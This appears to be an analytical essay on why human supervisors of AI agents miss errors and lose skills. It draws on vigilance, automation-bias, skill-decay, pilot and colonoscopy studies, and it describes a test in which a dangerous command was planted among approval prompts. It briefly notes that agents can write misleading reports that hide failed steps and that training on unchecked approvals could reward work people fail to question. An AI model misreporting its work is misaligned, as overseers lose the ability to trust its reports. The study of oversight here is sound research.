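BCG's summary of the article concludes that how teams, leaders and organisations shape the use of AI matters more than how much a person uses it. That conclusion suits BCG's business, because BCG sells advice on adopting AI and companies hire consultants to solve this sort of problem. The finding that AI can exhaust people is less obviously good for business. BCG's interest is therefore a stronger reason to be cautious about its remedies than about that finding. The finding also fits reports from many code reviewers, who told Newman and colleagues that reviewing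 now left them more drained.

Some independent evidence supports the relief that BCG found. *Healthcare Professionals' Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work* cites a systematic review which found that clinical AI's effect on mental workload varied considerably by application. Ambient documentation tools, which draft a doctor's notes from the conversation with the patient, were associated with lower mental workload and less burnout, although the reviewers rated the certainty of the evidence as moderate for workload and low for burnout. A doctor still has to check the notes, but that may be easier than writing them from memory because she has just had the conversation. Few supervisors of agents know the material that well before they start checking.

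### Where the saved time goes

Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye of the University of California, Berkeley, studied how AI changed people's working days in *AI Doesn't Reduce Work—It Intensifies It* (Harvard Business Review, 2026). They followed a US technology company with about 200 employees from April to December 2025. According to Isarta's *Does AI Reduce Work… or Increase Pressure?*, they observed employees in the office two days a week and held about forty interviews with staff in engineering, product, design and other functions. The company provided AI tools but didn't require anyone to use them.

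*Workforce health, productivity and AI* (Shemtob, 2026) summarises the interim findings. Employees began doing tasks from other people's jobs, and colleagues then had to review the results and coach them. Tasks also felt quicker and easier to start, so people started more of them and worked longer days. They switched between tasks more often and felt under more pressure than before they had AI.

These employees seem to have been like the developer who fills her saved hour with another hard task. Nobody had ordered them to do more, so the study helps explain how work can grow even when AI makes each task easier. It can't show how often this happens because it covered only one company. It also had no comparison group, so some of the pressure could have come from a busy year. And it looked at generative AI in general, so the findings don't isolate the effects of supervising agents.

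Lara Shemtob, Advait Sarkar and Kaveh Asanati argue in *Human-AI interaction is the new frontier of occupational health* (Occupational Medicine, 2026) that managers may give people too much other work if nobody has planned for the effort that supervision takes. *Human-AI interaction* (Management-Issues, 2026) quotes Shemtob's warning about "hidden workloads" that cancel out the benefit of automating a task. She wants employers to measure the demands of supervising AI and build them into people's jobs.

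A manager might see that an agent has taken over eight hours of an employee's weekly work and give her eight hours of new tasks. If she spends three hours a week instructing and checking the agent, her workload has grown by three hours, but the manager's records show no increase. Counting those hours would help, but it wouldn't measure how demanding they are. In *Working Well with AI*, Shemtob draws on earlier Microsoft research, which found that AI moves effort from gathering information to verifying it. Three hours of verification may be more tiring than three hours of the work the agent took over.

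The article is an editorial with no new measurements, so it can't show how large these hidden workloads are. Employers could measure them by recording supervision time and asking people to rate their workload several times a day. They would need to start before introducing the agents to have a baseline for comparison.

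## Why supervisors miss errors

Tired people miss more errors, but rested and conscientious supervisors miss them too. Suppose the travel booker's agent reserves a hotel for the wrong week. She may miss the mistake because she is tired from reading itineraries all afternoon, because another job kept her from checking the booking, because she opened it but believed the agent's summary, or because she only glanced at it after the last two hundred bookings were fine. Psychologists have studied these four mechanisms separately, mostly with simple displays and simulated cockpits. The cause matters because a rest break could help a tired supervisor but would probably do little for one who believes the agent's summary.

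### Watching for too long

People become less likely to detect rare signals the longer they watch for them, an effect called the vigilance decrement. Norman Mackworth, a psychologist who studied the problem for Britain's Royal Air Force, published the classic experiment in 1948. Observers spent two hours watching a pointer move around a blank dial, one step a second. They had to press a key whenever it took a double step, which happened twelve times each half hour.

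Observers missed about 16% of the double steps in the first half hour and about 26% in the second. After that, detection declined only slowly. A telephone call partway through the watch raised detection again, which suggests that the observers had missed steps because of lapsed attention rather than poor eyesight.

The double step in Mackworth's test lasted only a moment and left no trace, whereas a developer can reread an agent's changes later. Mackworth's result therefore applies best to people who watch an agent live or answer a long series of approval prompts, and less to someone who reviews four pull requests a day.

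### Having too much else to do

Busy people may also become complacent and check a system too rarely. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) gave 24 people without pilot training three jobs in a simulated cockpit. The participants had to keep a target centred with a joystick, manage the fuel by hand, and supervise an automated system that monitored the engine gauges and corrected faults. When the system occasionally missed a fault, the participants had to notice and deal with it.

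Half the participants used a system whose reliability stayed constant, and they caught about 33% of its failures. For the other half, reliability switched between high and low every ten minutes, and they caught about 82%. In a second experiment, participants watched only the gauges, without the joystick and fuel tasks, and caught nearly all the failures even when reliability was constant. The gauges were easy enough to read, but people who also had the other two tasks had largely stopped looking at them.

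A low detection rate doesn't prove that people checked too rarely. Someone doing three tasks at once has to neglect something, and it may be sensible to neglect the task that a machine usually does well. To show complacency in the strict sense, researchers have to work out how often a person should check and then record how often they do.

The experiment resembles the work of someone who runs several agents at once, because she has to divide her attention among them. Changing reliability kept people alert in the experiment, but it may not do the same for people who supervise agents, even though agents are also better at some tasks than others. In the simulator, reliability changed in long blocks, and each failure showed on a gauge. An agent can be right about one file and wrong about the next without anything on the screen indicating the error.

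### Taking the machine's word for it

Automation bias means following a machine's output instead of looking for and weighing evidence oneself. In an experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), students flew a simulated aircraft. Half of them had a computer aid that announced events and recommended actions. The researchers told these students that the aid was very reliable but imperfect, and that the gauges were always right.

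Students with the aid responded to only 59% of the events it failed to announce, even though the information they needed was in front of them. Students without the aid responded to 97% of those events. When the aid recommended something that the gauges contradicted, students followed the recommendation about 65% of the time. Psychologists call missing an unannounced event an error of omission and following bad advice an error of commission.

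The students in the simulated flight could check the aid by glancing at a gauge. Checking whether a coding agent has found the real cause of a fault can take an hour, so a supervisor has a much stronger reason to accept the agent's explanation without checking it. But a developer also has more at stake, because she has to deal with any faults left in her program, while the students had nothing to lose if the flight went badly.

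Earlier researchers had usually treated complacency as a problem of monitoring and automation bias as a problem of decisions. In a 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey argued that the two overlap and that attention is central to both. A student who follows bad advice without looking at the gauge has checked too little and has also relied on the machine's advice to make the decision. They found that complacency arises when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention, as they did in the simulated cockpit.

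Both experts and novices showed complacency and automation bias. Simple practice didn't overcome complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias. Automation bias also affected teams, so if a firm adds a second approver, both approvers may trust the same summary.

Expertise helps supervisors find errors. An experienced lawyer who reads a contract closely will find faults that a trainee can't recognise. But her experience doesn't guarantee that she will read it closely, and if she has lost some of her skill, she may recognise fewer faults even when she does.

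### When errors are rare

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for tools in images resembling airport baggage scans. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. When tools were rarer, people also gave up sooner on images where they found nothing.

People in the last condition had learned that "nothing here" was almost always the right answer and gave it more readily, even though the tools were no harder to see. This differs from the vigilance decrement because it depends on how common the targets are, not only on how long someone has been searching. A reviewer who starts fresh every morning could still miss errors this way if her agent is rarely wrong.

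A supervisor's false alarms can lead her to miss more errors, especially when errors are rare. Suppose she catches 80% of errors but wrongly objects to 5% of good outputs. If 100 of 1,000 outputs contain an error, she raises 80 justified objections and 45 mistaken ones. If only ten do, she raises eight justified objections and about 50 mistaken ones. Each mistaken objection takes up somebody's time, so she will probably start to object less and let some real errors through.

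The baggage experiment is an imperfect model of review. Participants made quick decisions about one image after another, and some of their misses may have been hasty key presses that they would have corrected if given the chance, as reviewers usually are. But reviewers also have a disadvantage, because an agent's errors have no standard form, whereas the participants knew they were looking for a tool.

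### The out-of-the-loop problem

Once an error is noticed, someone has to correct it. The out-of-the-loop problem is the slow or poor takeover by a person who has been watching a process instead of performing it. In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995), Endsley and Kiris studied this problem using a navigation task and an expert system, an early kind of rule-based advisory software. Participants worked at different levels of control, from making every decision themselves to leaving the decisions to the software. Then the software failed, and they had to continue without it.

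People who had left more to the software took longer to decide after it failed. They also had poorer situation awareness, which is knowing what is going on in a system, understanding what it implies and anticipating what will happen next. Endsley and Kiris considered several causes, including lost skill and lapses of vigilance, but thought the most likely was a shift from active to passive processing. People who watch the software choose a route can see the same map, but they don't have to work out why one road is better than another, as they would if they were choosing.

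If this explanation is right, watching more carefully would only partly help. A supervisor could read everything on the screen and still be slow to take over, because she never had to weigh the alternatives. This is consistent with the experience of a developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues, who spent a long time finding where to change a font size in code his agent had written. He was under no time pressure, so the delay did little harm, but it would do more during a service failure.

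### What more automation does to performance

If people lose track of a process when software takes over the decisions, more automation should help on ordinary days and hurt when something breaks. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall harder. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, defend a meta-analysis of 18 experiments that three of them had published with a colleague in 2014. (DOA stands for degree of automation, which rises when a machine takes over later stages of a task or does more within a stage.)

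Few of the original papers reported effect sizes, so the 2014 analysis used rankings. Within each experiment, it ranked the versions of the system by degree of automation and by how well people performed with them, treating versions as tied if they didn't differ significantly. It then calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of +1 means that every step up in automation went with better performance, −1 means that every step up went with worse performance, and 0 means there was no consistent pattern.

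| Outcome | Experiments | Average correlation with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Workload, as people rated it themselves | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Performance after the automation breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |

The benefit on ordinary days is the clearest result. The workload result is borderline. With more automation, workload fell in six experiments, rose in two and did not differ in four. The results for situation awareness are mixed. This method counts all significant differences equally, whatever their size, so it can't show how much worse performance becomes.

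The analysis is best known for finding a boundary between systems that only gather or interpret information and systems that recommend or take an action. Six of the experiments compared the two. Across these six, the correlation between the degree of automation and ordinary performance rose to +0.68, and the correlation with performance after a breakdown fell to −0.90. The researchers suggested that choosing an action keeps a person engaged enough to take over.

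A correlation of −0.90 is strong, but only two of those six experiments measured performance after a breakdown, and the same three researchers ran both. The boundary is plausible and fits Endsley and Kiris's explanation, but this evidence is too limited to establish it, especially for AI agents, which always cross it because they choose and carry out actions.

The last row of the table also counts only breakdowns in which the automation stopped altogether and people had to do the task by hand. AI agents sometimes stop working, but they more often keep going and produce something wrong. The 2014 analysis counted failures to notice wrong advice as signs of poor situation awareness, so the third row is more relevant to somebody reviewing an agent's work, but its evidence is weaker. Five of its 11 experiments found that situation awareness declined with more automation, four found no effect and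 two found an improvement.

### The dispute over real workplaces

Most participants in the 18 experiments were students. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning point out that only four of the experiments used anyone else, and that one of those gave military personnel a task outside their expertise. These four experiments showed almost none of the predicted drawbacks. Jamieson and Skraaning accept that the trade-off may hold for tasks a student can learn in a few hours, but doubt that it holds for complex work, where many automatic devices run at once and nobody can place the whole arrangement on a single scale.

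*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) reports a test of how the degree of automation affected licensed operating crews in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear power plant. The crews' situation awareness improved as the degree of automation increased. More automation neither reduced their workload nor made them worse at handling failures.

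Wickens and colleagues reply that the experiment didn't test their claim. The automation was software that helped crews carry out test procedures on the plant's pressure relief system. A valve in the plant failed, but the software kept working, and one would expect good software to help a crew deal with a broken valve. The experimenters measured situation awareness by asking operators which readings were important, so an operator could score well without knowing whether the valve was open or shut. Each condition also had only eight crews, which may have been too few to detect a difference. The operators also said they felt more out of the loop with more automation.

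These objections are substantial, and the one about the valve is probably decisive for anyone interested in AI agents, because a supervisor's worst problem is an agent that makes mistakes and the crews never had to detect a mistake by their software. But removing evidence against the lumberjack effect doesn't provide evidence that it occurs among professionals, and Wickens and colleagues themselves call its application to complex real work an open issue.

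The two sides disagree less than it seems about an office that is adopting agents. An agent's supervisor knows her job well and has colleagues to ask, like the nuclear crew, but her software can be wrong, like the students'. Neither set of experiments combines these conditions, so the size of the effect for an experienced accountant or programmer is unknown.

### How a better agent can let more errors through

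Suppose a company replaces its agent with one that makes mistakes less than a third as often. Because the new agent is better, people give it three times as much work, and they miss a larger share of its errors.

| | Earlier agent | Later agent |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Share with an error | 10% | 3% |
| Errors made | 100 | 90 |
| Share of errors caught | 80% | 60% |
| Errors that pass | 20 | 36 |

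The number of errors that reach customers is the number of outputs, multiplied by the share that contain an error, multiplied by the share of those errors that nobody catches. The share of outputs with an unnoticed error has fallen from 2% to 1.2%, but customers receive 80% more errors in total because the number of outputs has tripled.

The increase from 20 missed errors with the earlier agent to 36 comes entirely from weaker detection. If supervisors had still caught 80% of errors, only 18 would have passed. They need to catch about 78% to keep the number at 20. Whether 36 missed errors are worse than 20 also depends on how serious each error is and on the value of the extra 2,000 outputs.

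Supervisors could catch a smaller share of errors because errors have become rare, as in the baggage experiment, or because they run out of time. Suppose they catch 80% of errors when they read carefully and 20% when they skim, and have time to read 2,000 outputs carefully. With 1,000 outputs, they read everything carefully and catch 80% of errors. With 3,000, they have to skim the last thousand, so their average falls to 60% even though they are no less attentive, and with 6,000 it falls to 40%.

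Oversight saturation is the point at which supervisors receive more output than they can examine, so any further output gets less scrutiny or none. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, lists it among the failures that can emerge when many agents work together. A chain of agents can act faster than a person can step in, so a saturated supervisor may also understand a problem too late to stop it.

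Reviewers at the company that He and colleagues studied seem to have reached the limit of how much they could read carefully. They wrote about as many comments as before, while approvals without comments doubled. A manager who counted approvals would have seen no sign of trouble, because approvals keep rising after reviewers reach that limit.

Saturation needs a different response from the other mechanisms. The company has to reduce the number of outputs, make them quicker to check, or decide openly which ones to leave unread, because rest and reminders to stay alert won't give supervisors time to read every output.

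### A test with a planted error

Researchers can measure how well supervisors detect errors only if they know where the errors are, and the simplest way to know is to plant them. Anthropic planted a clearly dangerous command among its testers' approval prompts, and most of the testers approved it.

The share of testers who refused the command fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This looks like a vigilance decrement, a decline in attention during long monitoring, although boredom and haste to finish could produce the same pattern. The drop in refusals accounts for a fairly small part of the problem. About 83% of testers approved the command even early in a session, so something other than long monitoring must explain most of those approvals.

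Rarity is a plausible explanation, because the testers saw one dangerous command among many harmless ones. They also had a coding job to finish, so the prompts competed with their main task for attention, as the gauges did in the 1993 experiment. A prompt that proposes a command can also seem like a recommendation from a competent colleague. The test doesn't distinguish between these explanations, which would call for different remedies. An experiment to distinguish them would have to vary how often errors occur, how many other tasks people have and how long they have been reviewing.

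The refusal rate is also an imperfect measure of how many testers noticed the danger. Some may have recognised it and approved the command anyway, assuming that nothing bad could happen in a test. Others may have refused without understanding why the command was dangerous. Researchers could check this by asking testers afterwards what the command would have done.

The planted command was short and visible, and anyone who read it would have seen that it was dangerous. The test therefore provides little evidence of how well reviewers detect an error in 300 lines of working code. Reviewers have more time and expect to find faults, but they also have more to read, and the error may look like a reasonable choice.

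### How well the older findings fit AI agents

An agent's mistake often looks like good work, unlike an engine gauge in the red, which anyone trained on the simulator can recognize as a problem. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* cites studies in which people took fluent writing or citations as signs of accuracy. Agents can also write misleading reports of their work, for instance by hiding a failed step. A supervisor who reads the report instead of the work is relying on the agent she is supposed to check.

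The same paper also warns of anchoring, where people are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own. A doctor who reads a suggested diagnosis before examining the patient may look mainly for signs that fit it. Few code reviewers have time to work out their own solution before seeing the agent's.

Supervisors also miss errors because agents make many different kinds. A baggage screener gets better at spotting knives by looking at many knives, but a supervisor who catches a wrong date on Monday may face an invented legal case on Tuesday and a deleted file on Wednesday. A checklist of past errors helps if the agent repeats them, but to catch new kinds, she needs an independent idea of what the result should look like. For example, a developer who doesn't know that the accounts department needs customer orders could read every line of code for a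 button that deletes them and still approve it.

The four mechanisms apply only to errors that a person could have detected by looking properly. Many of an agent's errors probably can't be detected that way. The older experiments may therefore understate how many errors people miss, at least in unfamiliar work. They may overstate it where programs do part of the checking, because a failing test attracts more attention than a double step on Mackworth's dial did.

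Perhaps the biggest difference is that supervisors often discover agents' errors long after approving the work, or never, whereas participants in a simulator encountered the failure while still at the controls. If a customer finds an error months after a reviewer missed it, the reviewer may not connect it with her review, and someone else may fix it without telling her.

Supervisors judge an agent by the errors they catch, so it seems more reliable when they miss some. Suppose an agent makes 90 errors in 3,000 outputs, an error rate of 3%. If supervisors catch 54 of them, the agent will appear to be wrong 1.8% of the time. If they check less carefully and catch only 27, it will appear to be wrong 0.9% of the time. The less they check, the more reliable the agent looks, which gives them a reason to check even less. A company can break this cycle by having someone re-examine a random sample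 of approved work, since the result doesn't depend on what the first reviewer noticed.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* suggests that a similar cycle could occur in training. Developers commonly train language models on human feedback. If people approve flawed work and a developer later trains a model on those approvals, the model could learn to produce more of the work that people fail to question. The paper argues for this risk but does not measure it, and its importance depends on which approvals companies use and how they filter them.

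## How supervisors lose skills they no longer practise

A supervisor who reads an agent's work closely can still miss an error if she no longer knows the task well enough to recognise it. Skill decay is the loss of a skill through lack of practice. Bainbridge expected it in plant operators, and researchers have measured it in trainees, airline pilots and, more recently, doctors who use AI. How much people lose depends heavily on the kind of skill. After two years of handing her coding to agents, a developer may write a loop as easily as before but struggle to work out why a program fails.

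### What fades, and how fast

In a typical experiment on skill decay, people learn a task, stop doing it for a while and then try it again. Arthur, Bennett and colleagues (1998), in *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention*, combined results from 53 articles. After more than a year without practice, the average loss was 1.3 or 1.4 standard deviations (the paper's table and its summary differ slightly). Someone who had been in the middle of a group of 100 would then do about as well as the person who had been tenth from the bottom.

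The paper doesn't reliably show how quickly people lose skills. Half of the 178 results in the main analysis came from gaps in practice of one to seven days, and only three came from gaps of more than a year. The average loss was 1.0 after one to seven days but 0.65 after one to three months. People don't regain a skill by waiting, so this difference must come from differences in the experiments' tasks and methods.

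A newer and larger analysis, *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), drew on 457 reports and treated time as a continuous variable. Without practice, people lost half of their gains in accuracy after about six and a half months and half of their gains in speed after about thirteen. The analysis covers only skills that involve movement, so it doesn't give a rate of loss for reviewing contracts or code. Skills learned in training for real jobs may also last longer. *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, which combined 35 manuscripts, found an average loss of 0.38 standard deviations and no clear linear relationship between the loss and the time without practice.

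Arthur and colleagues also compared different kinds of task.

| Contrast | Smaller average loss | Larger average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Physical or mental | Physical: 0.75 | Mental: 1.15 |
| Fixed or open-ended | Fixed sequences, such as pre-flight checks: 0.71 | Continuous tasks, such as tracking and problem solving: 1.04 |
| Measured by speed or accuracy | Speed: 0.32 | Accuracy: 1.00 |

Supervising is mental, open-ended work that depends on accuracy, so all three contrasts are discouraging. The second, about open-ended tasks, is the least certain because Arthur and colleagues had predicted the opposite from earlier studies. All three also combine short and long gaps in practice, so part of each difference could come from the length of the gap.

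Most of these experiments differ from supervision in two ways. The participants had usually learned the task recently, and they then stopped doing it completely. A developer with fifteen years' experience still works with code every day, even if an agent writes most of it. She has also practised far beyond basic competence, which earlier reviewers considered the best protection against forgetting. Arthur and colleagues could barely test that idea, because 83% of their results lacked information about extra practice.

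### Pilots who seldom fly by hand

Airline pilots are a closer comparison, because they are experts who work every week while computers do much of the flying. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator. They averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours. Only two said they at least sometimes practised with all the main flying aids off, and none ever navigated without the flight computer's route.

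The pilots mostly flew well by hand. As they approached the airport area, they strayed more than 300 feet from an assigned altitude in 10% of cases when they flew by hand and in 2% when they used the autopilot, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Speed errors were most common after an abandoned landing, mainly when the pilots steered by hand and left the throttle on automatic. They made speed errors in 12 of 32 such cases, and in 2 of 32 when they also controlled the throttle by hand. Mixing manual and automatic control seems to have caused more trouble than flying entirely by hand.

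Navigation was much worse. Without the flight computer, the 16 pilots had to follow radio beacons and a paper chart. All but one could still tune the equipment, and all but one reached the beacon, but they had trouble keeping track of where they were and what came next. Four didn't start a descent to an altitude they had just read aloud from the chart, seven misjudged the point at which to abandon the landing, and three went below the minimum safe altitude. Only one pilot completed the route without an error of this kind.

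The researchers then made instruments fail, after secretly switching off the system that would have warned the pilots.

| Faulty instrument | Said something was wrong | Checked other instruments | Left the assigned path or nearly stalled | Worked out the problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter | 100% | 69% | 75% | 81% |
| Heading indicator | 94% | 63% | 38% | 56% |
| Airspeed | 100% | 94% | 94% | 94% |

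Nearly every pilot noticed something was wrong, but many didn't follow it up well. All five who failed to check the second altimeter drifted off their altitude. Half of the pilots set off the stall warning at least four times before resolving the airspeed problem, and one set it off 13 times. Those who practised handling puzzling instrument readings in regular training did no better, perhaps because that training covered only a few familiar faults. A developer could be in a similar position if she senses that an agent's repair is odd but no longer knows where to look next.

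Casner and colleagues didn't test the same pilots earlier in their careers or compare them with pilots of less automated aircraft, so some may never have been good at navigating by beacon under pressure or diagnosing an altimeter fault without a warning. The contrast between manual and cognitive skills is still fairly convincing, because it matches a 1971 experiment they cite, in which newly trained pilots stopped flying for four months. Their control of the aircraft held up well, while their memory for procedures and awareness of the situation declined.

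Other studies found clearer losses in hand-flying. For *Flying the Needles* (2016), Haslbeck and Hoermann asked 126 randomly selected airline pilots to land without the usual aids. Long-haul pilots were less precise than short-haul pilots, and recent practice predicted precision better than total experience or time since flight school did.

In *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots* (Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, 2014), 7 of 27 long-haul captains strayed outside the limits for keeping their licence, compared with 2 of 30 short-haul first officers. The captains had more than four times as many total flying hours, but had made about 3 landings in the previous month, compared with about 17 for the first officers. The captains were also 20 years older on average and flew a much heavier aircraft, so practice may not explain the whole difference.

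These results conflict less with Casner's than they seem to, partly because Casner and colleagues counted only large errors, whereas the long-haul studies measured small deviations from the ideal path. A rusty pilot could stray further from that path without making a large error. Casner and colleagues report that a 2010 study by Ebbatson and others likewise found some rustiness but few errors that mattered. Casner's pilots were also volunteers, who may have been better than average. Long-haul pilots would make few landings even without automation, so their loss of skill shows the effect of scarce practice, which automation may not have caused.

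Pilots may not notice that their skills have declined. Haslbeck and colleagues cite a 2008 study by Gillen in which pilots rated their own flying higher than their simulator performance justified. Developers may therefore be too optimistic when their company asks whether they could still do the work without agents.

### Colonoscopy with and without AI

The best-known evidence on AI and skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera. Doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and hospitals track the share of examinations that find at least one. Detection software marks suspicious spots on the video while the doctor works, but it isn't an agent because it takes no action.

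Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI software for colonoscopy. Doctors then used it in some examinations and not in others. The researchers looked only at examinations done without it, in the three months before the software was introduced and the three months after. Nineteen experienced doctors carried out these examinations, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning.

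| | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Examinations without AI | 795 | 648 |
| Examinations that found an adenoma | 226 | 145 |
| Detection rate | 28.4% | 22.4% |

The share of examinations that found an adenoma fell by six percentage points, with an uncertainty range of 1.6 to 10.5 points. That is about 60 fewer patients with a detected adenoma per 1,000 examinations. After adjustment for other factors, the odds of finding one were still 31% lower.

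Nobody randomly assigned doctors or periods to AI, so something else may have caused some or all of the drop. The patients examined without AI in the second period may have been at lower risk. If doctors find adenomas in 40% of older patients and 15% of younger ones, the share of older patients would have to fall from about 54% to 30% to produce the whole drop without any loss of skill. A shift that large seems unlikely to have escaped the adjustment, but a smaller one could account for part of the drop. Three months is also a short period, with an average of only 34 examinations per doctor after AI arrived, and seasonal differences or other changes at the centres could have contributed.

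The drop may also have been too fast to be a loss of skill. These doctors had long experience and were still examining patients regularly, so they are unlikely to have forgotten what an adenoma looks like within three months. They may have started to search less actively because they were used to software pointing things out. That change of habit might be much easier to reverse than a loss of skill.

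A Norwegian trial gives some support to this interpretation. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The trial counted examinations that found at least one polyp of five millimetres or more, whether or not the growth was an adenoma.

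| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly better or worse after the AI was removed than before it was introduced. Six doctors got worse, five got better and two stayed about the same, which is roughly what chance would produce.

Pedersen and colleagues point out that they tested doctors who had stopped using AI, while the Polish study tested doctors who were still using it for other patients. If the effect comes from a habit of relying on AI, it could have appeared in the Polish study but faded by the time the Norwegian doctors were tested. The experienced Norwegian doctors also found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it. Yuichi Mori worked on both studies, so the disagreement isn't between opposing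 groups of researchers.

The Norwegian result is also too imprecise to rule out a real loss. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall in the Polish study. Some of the less experienced doctors did fewer than 30 examinations in the last phase. The doctors estimated polyp size by eye, and the trial left out small polyps, which a less attentive doctor might be most likely to miss.

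Pedersen and colleagues also describe a study by Okumura and others in which detection without AI held steady over three years of use, although continued improvement by some doctors could have hidden a loss. A more decisive study would randomly choose which patients doctors examine without AI, and test the same doctors during AI use and again some months after its removal. The Polish study is a reason to watch for a decline, but it doesn't establish that AI caused a lasting one.

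### Does oversight weaken the overseer?

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, a position paper by Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi, makes the strongest claim about agents, that "oversight degrades the overseer". To oversee an agent, a person has to follow what it is doing, judge whether its steps are sound and know the field well. But the more she uses it, the fewer occasions she has to look for evidence, weigh different views and build up knowledge. Her ability to oversee the agent therefore declines just as it takes on more.

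There is good reason to think that people get worse at a task they have handed over, but the evidence does not show that overseeing itself causes the loss. If it did, people who supervise closely should lose more skill than people who leave the agent alone. Casner's study of pilots suggests the opposite. About every two minutes, researchers asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the flight or something else. Those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors and took longer to recover from an airspeed fault.

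Casner and colleagues suggest that the attentive pilots had kept their skills by following along while the computer flew. A study of 16 pilots is weak evidence for a general rule, and people who are easily distracted may make more errors regardless of how they have spent their careers. Still, the result fits the idea that skills decline from lack of practice, and that close oversight may provide some of that practice.

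Most of the paper's evidence about agents comes from interviews and developers' own accounts. Some developers describe approving an agent's steps as stultifying, or as babysitting. Dhanorkar's interviewees had trouble understanding the code their agents wrote, but they may not have lost the ability to write it themselves. To show skill decay, researchers would have to test people without the agent and compare the results with their earlier performance.

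The paper also cites a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. This is even less direct evidence of skill loss. Lower brain activity during a task suggests that a person is doing less of the work, which is expected when a machine does part of it, but it doesn't show that they couldn't write the essay alone the following week.

The rest of the evidence comes from other tools, and it could overstate or understate how much skill people lose when they supervise agents. A doctor using the colonoscopy software still handles the camera and decides what to remove, so she keeps practising most of her job. A coding agent takes over the search, diagnosis and repair, which leaves the developer less to practise. But a developer who reads 300 lines of new code uses more of her skill than a pilot who watches an autopilot hold altitude.

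Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that agents are much more demanding, because the user has to authorise an agent's actions while it works, whereas a search engine returns documents for the user to judge. This reply addresses mental effort better than loss of skill. Getting used to agents won't restore a skill that people have stopped practising, though they could adapt by keeping some of the work for themselves.

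Another objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. The reply is that a supervisor needs judgement to use an explanation, and that judgement fades without practice. This seems right about explanations, but less so about automatic checks. A test that checks whether customer orders survive a deletion still works when the supervisor's skills have faded, although she needs skill to decide which tests to write.

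They also reject the idea that more trustworthy agents will soon make human oversight unnecessary, because that would depend on advances nobody has demonstrated. Existing laws and safety frameworks still require people to oversee agents. Better agents could worsen supervisors' loss of skill before making it irrelevant, since people hand over more work to an agent that seldom fails.

### A simple model of practice and skill

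How much work a person has to do by hand to keep a skill depends on how fast she learns and forgets. The following model illustrates this, but none of its numbers come from a study of supervisors.

Suppose she does a share *u* of her work by hand. Let *S* be her skill as a share of its maximum. Practice closes part of the gap between her skill and the maximum, so it adds *g* × *u* × (1 − *S*) each month, where *g* is her learning rate. Skill fades in proportion to what she has and how much work she hands over, so she loses *k* × (1 − *u*) × *S* each month, where *k* is the decay rate. Her skill stops changing when the gain equals the loss:

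*S* = *gu* ÷ (*gu* + *k*(1 − *u*))

If she learns four times as fast as she forgets, so that *g* is four times *k*, the formula gives these levels:

| Share of work done by hand | Level at which skill settles |
|---|---|
| 100% | 100% |
| 75% | 92% |
| 50% | 80% |
| 25% | 57% |
| 10% | 31% |
| 5% | 17% |

A supervisor who hands over half of her work loses 20 percentage points of skill, and she loses another 49 if her share then falls from half to a tenth. A team could therefore delegate a good deal with little apparent harm, conclude that skill decay isn't a problem, and then lose much more skill the next time it delegates more.

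The loss also takes time to appear. Suppose an unused skill would halve in a year, and a developer at full skill suddenly cuts her manual work to a tenth of what it was. Her skill would fall to about 75% of its original level after six months, 59% after a year and 42% after two years, and would eventually level off at about 31%. If her employer tests her after three months, she will still look fairly capable.

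The results depend heavily on how fast a supervisor learns relative to how fast she forgets. If she learned 20 times as fast as she forgot, doing a tenth of the work by hand would keep her skill at 69%, compared with only 10% if the two rates were equal. The ratio also varies between skills within a job. Casner's pilots kept most of their hand-flying skill with little practice, so the ratio for that skill must be very high, while the ratio for diagnosis is probably much lower.

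The model probably overstates how much skill experts lose, because it predicts that an unused skill eventually disappears, and people rarely forget a profession completely. It may understate the loss when people keep only the easy tasks. A developer who does the easiest tenth of the work by hand gets little practice in diagnosing hard faults. Some people may also stop practising by choice, like the developers who withheld tasks from METR's later experiment.

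### Whether reviewing counts as practice

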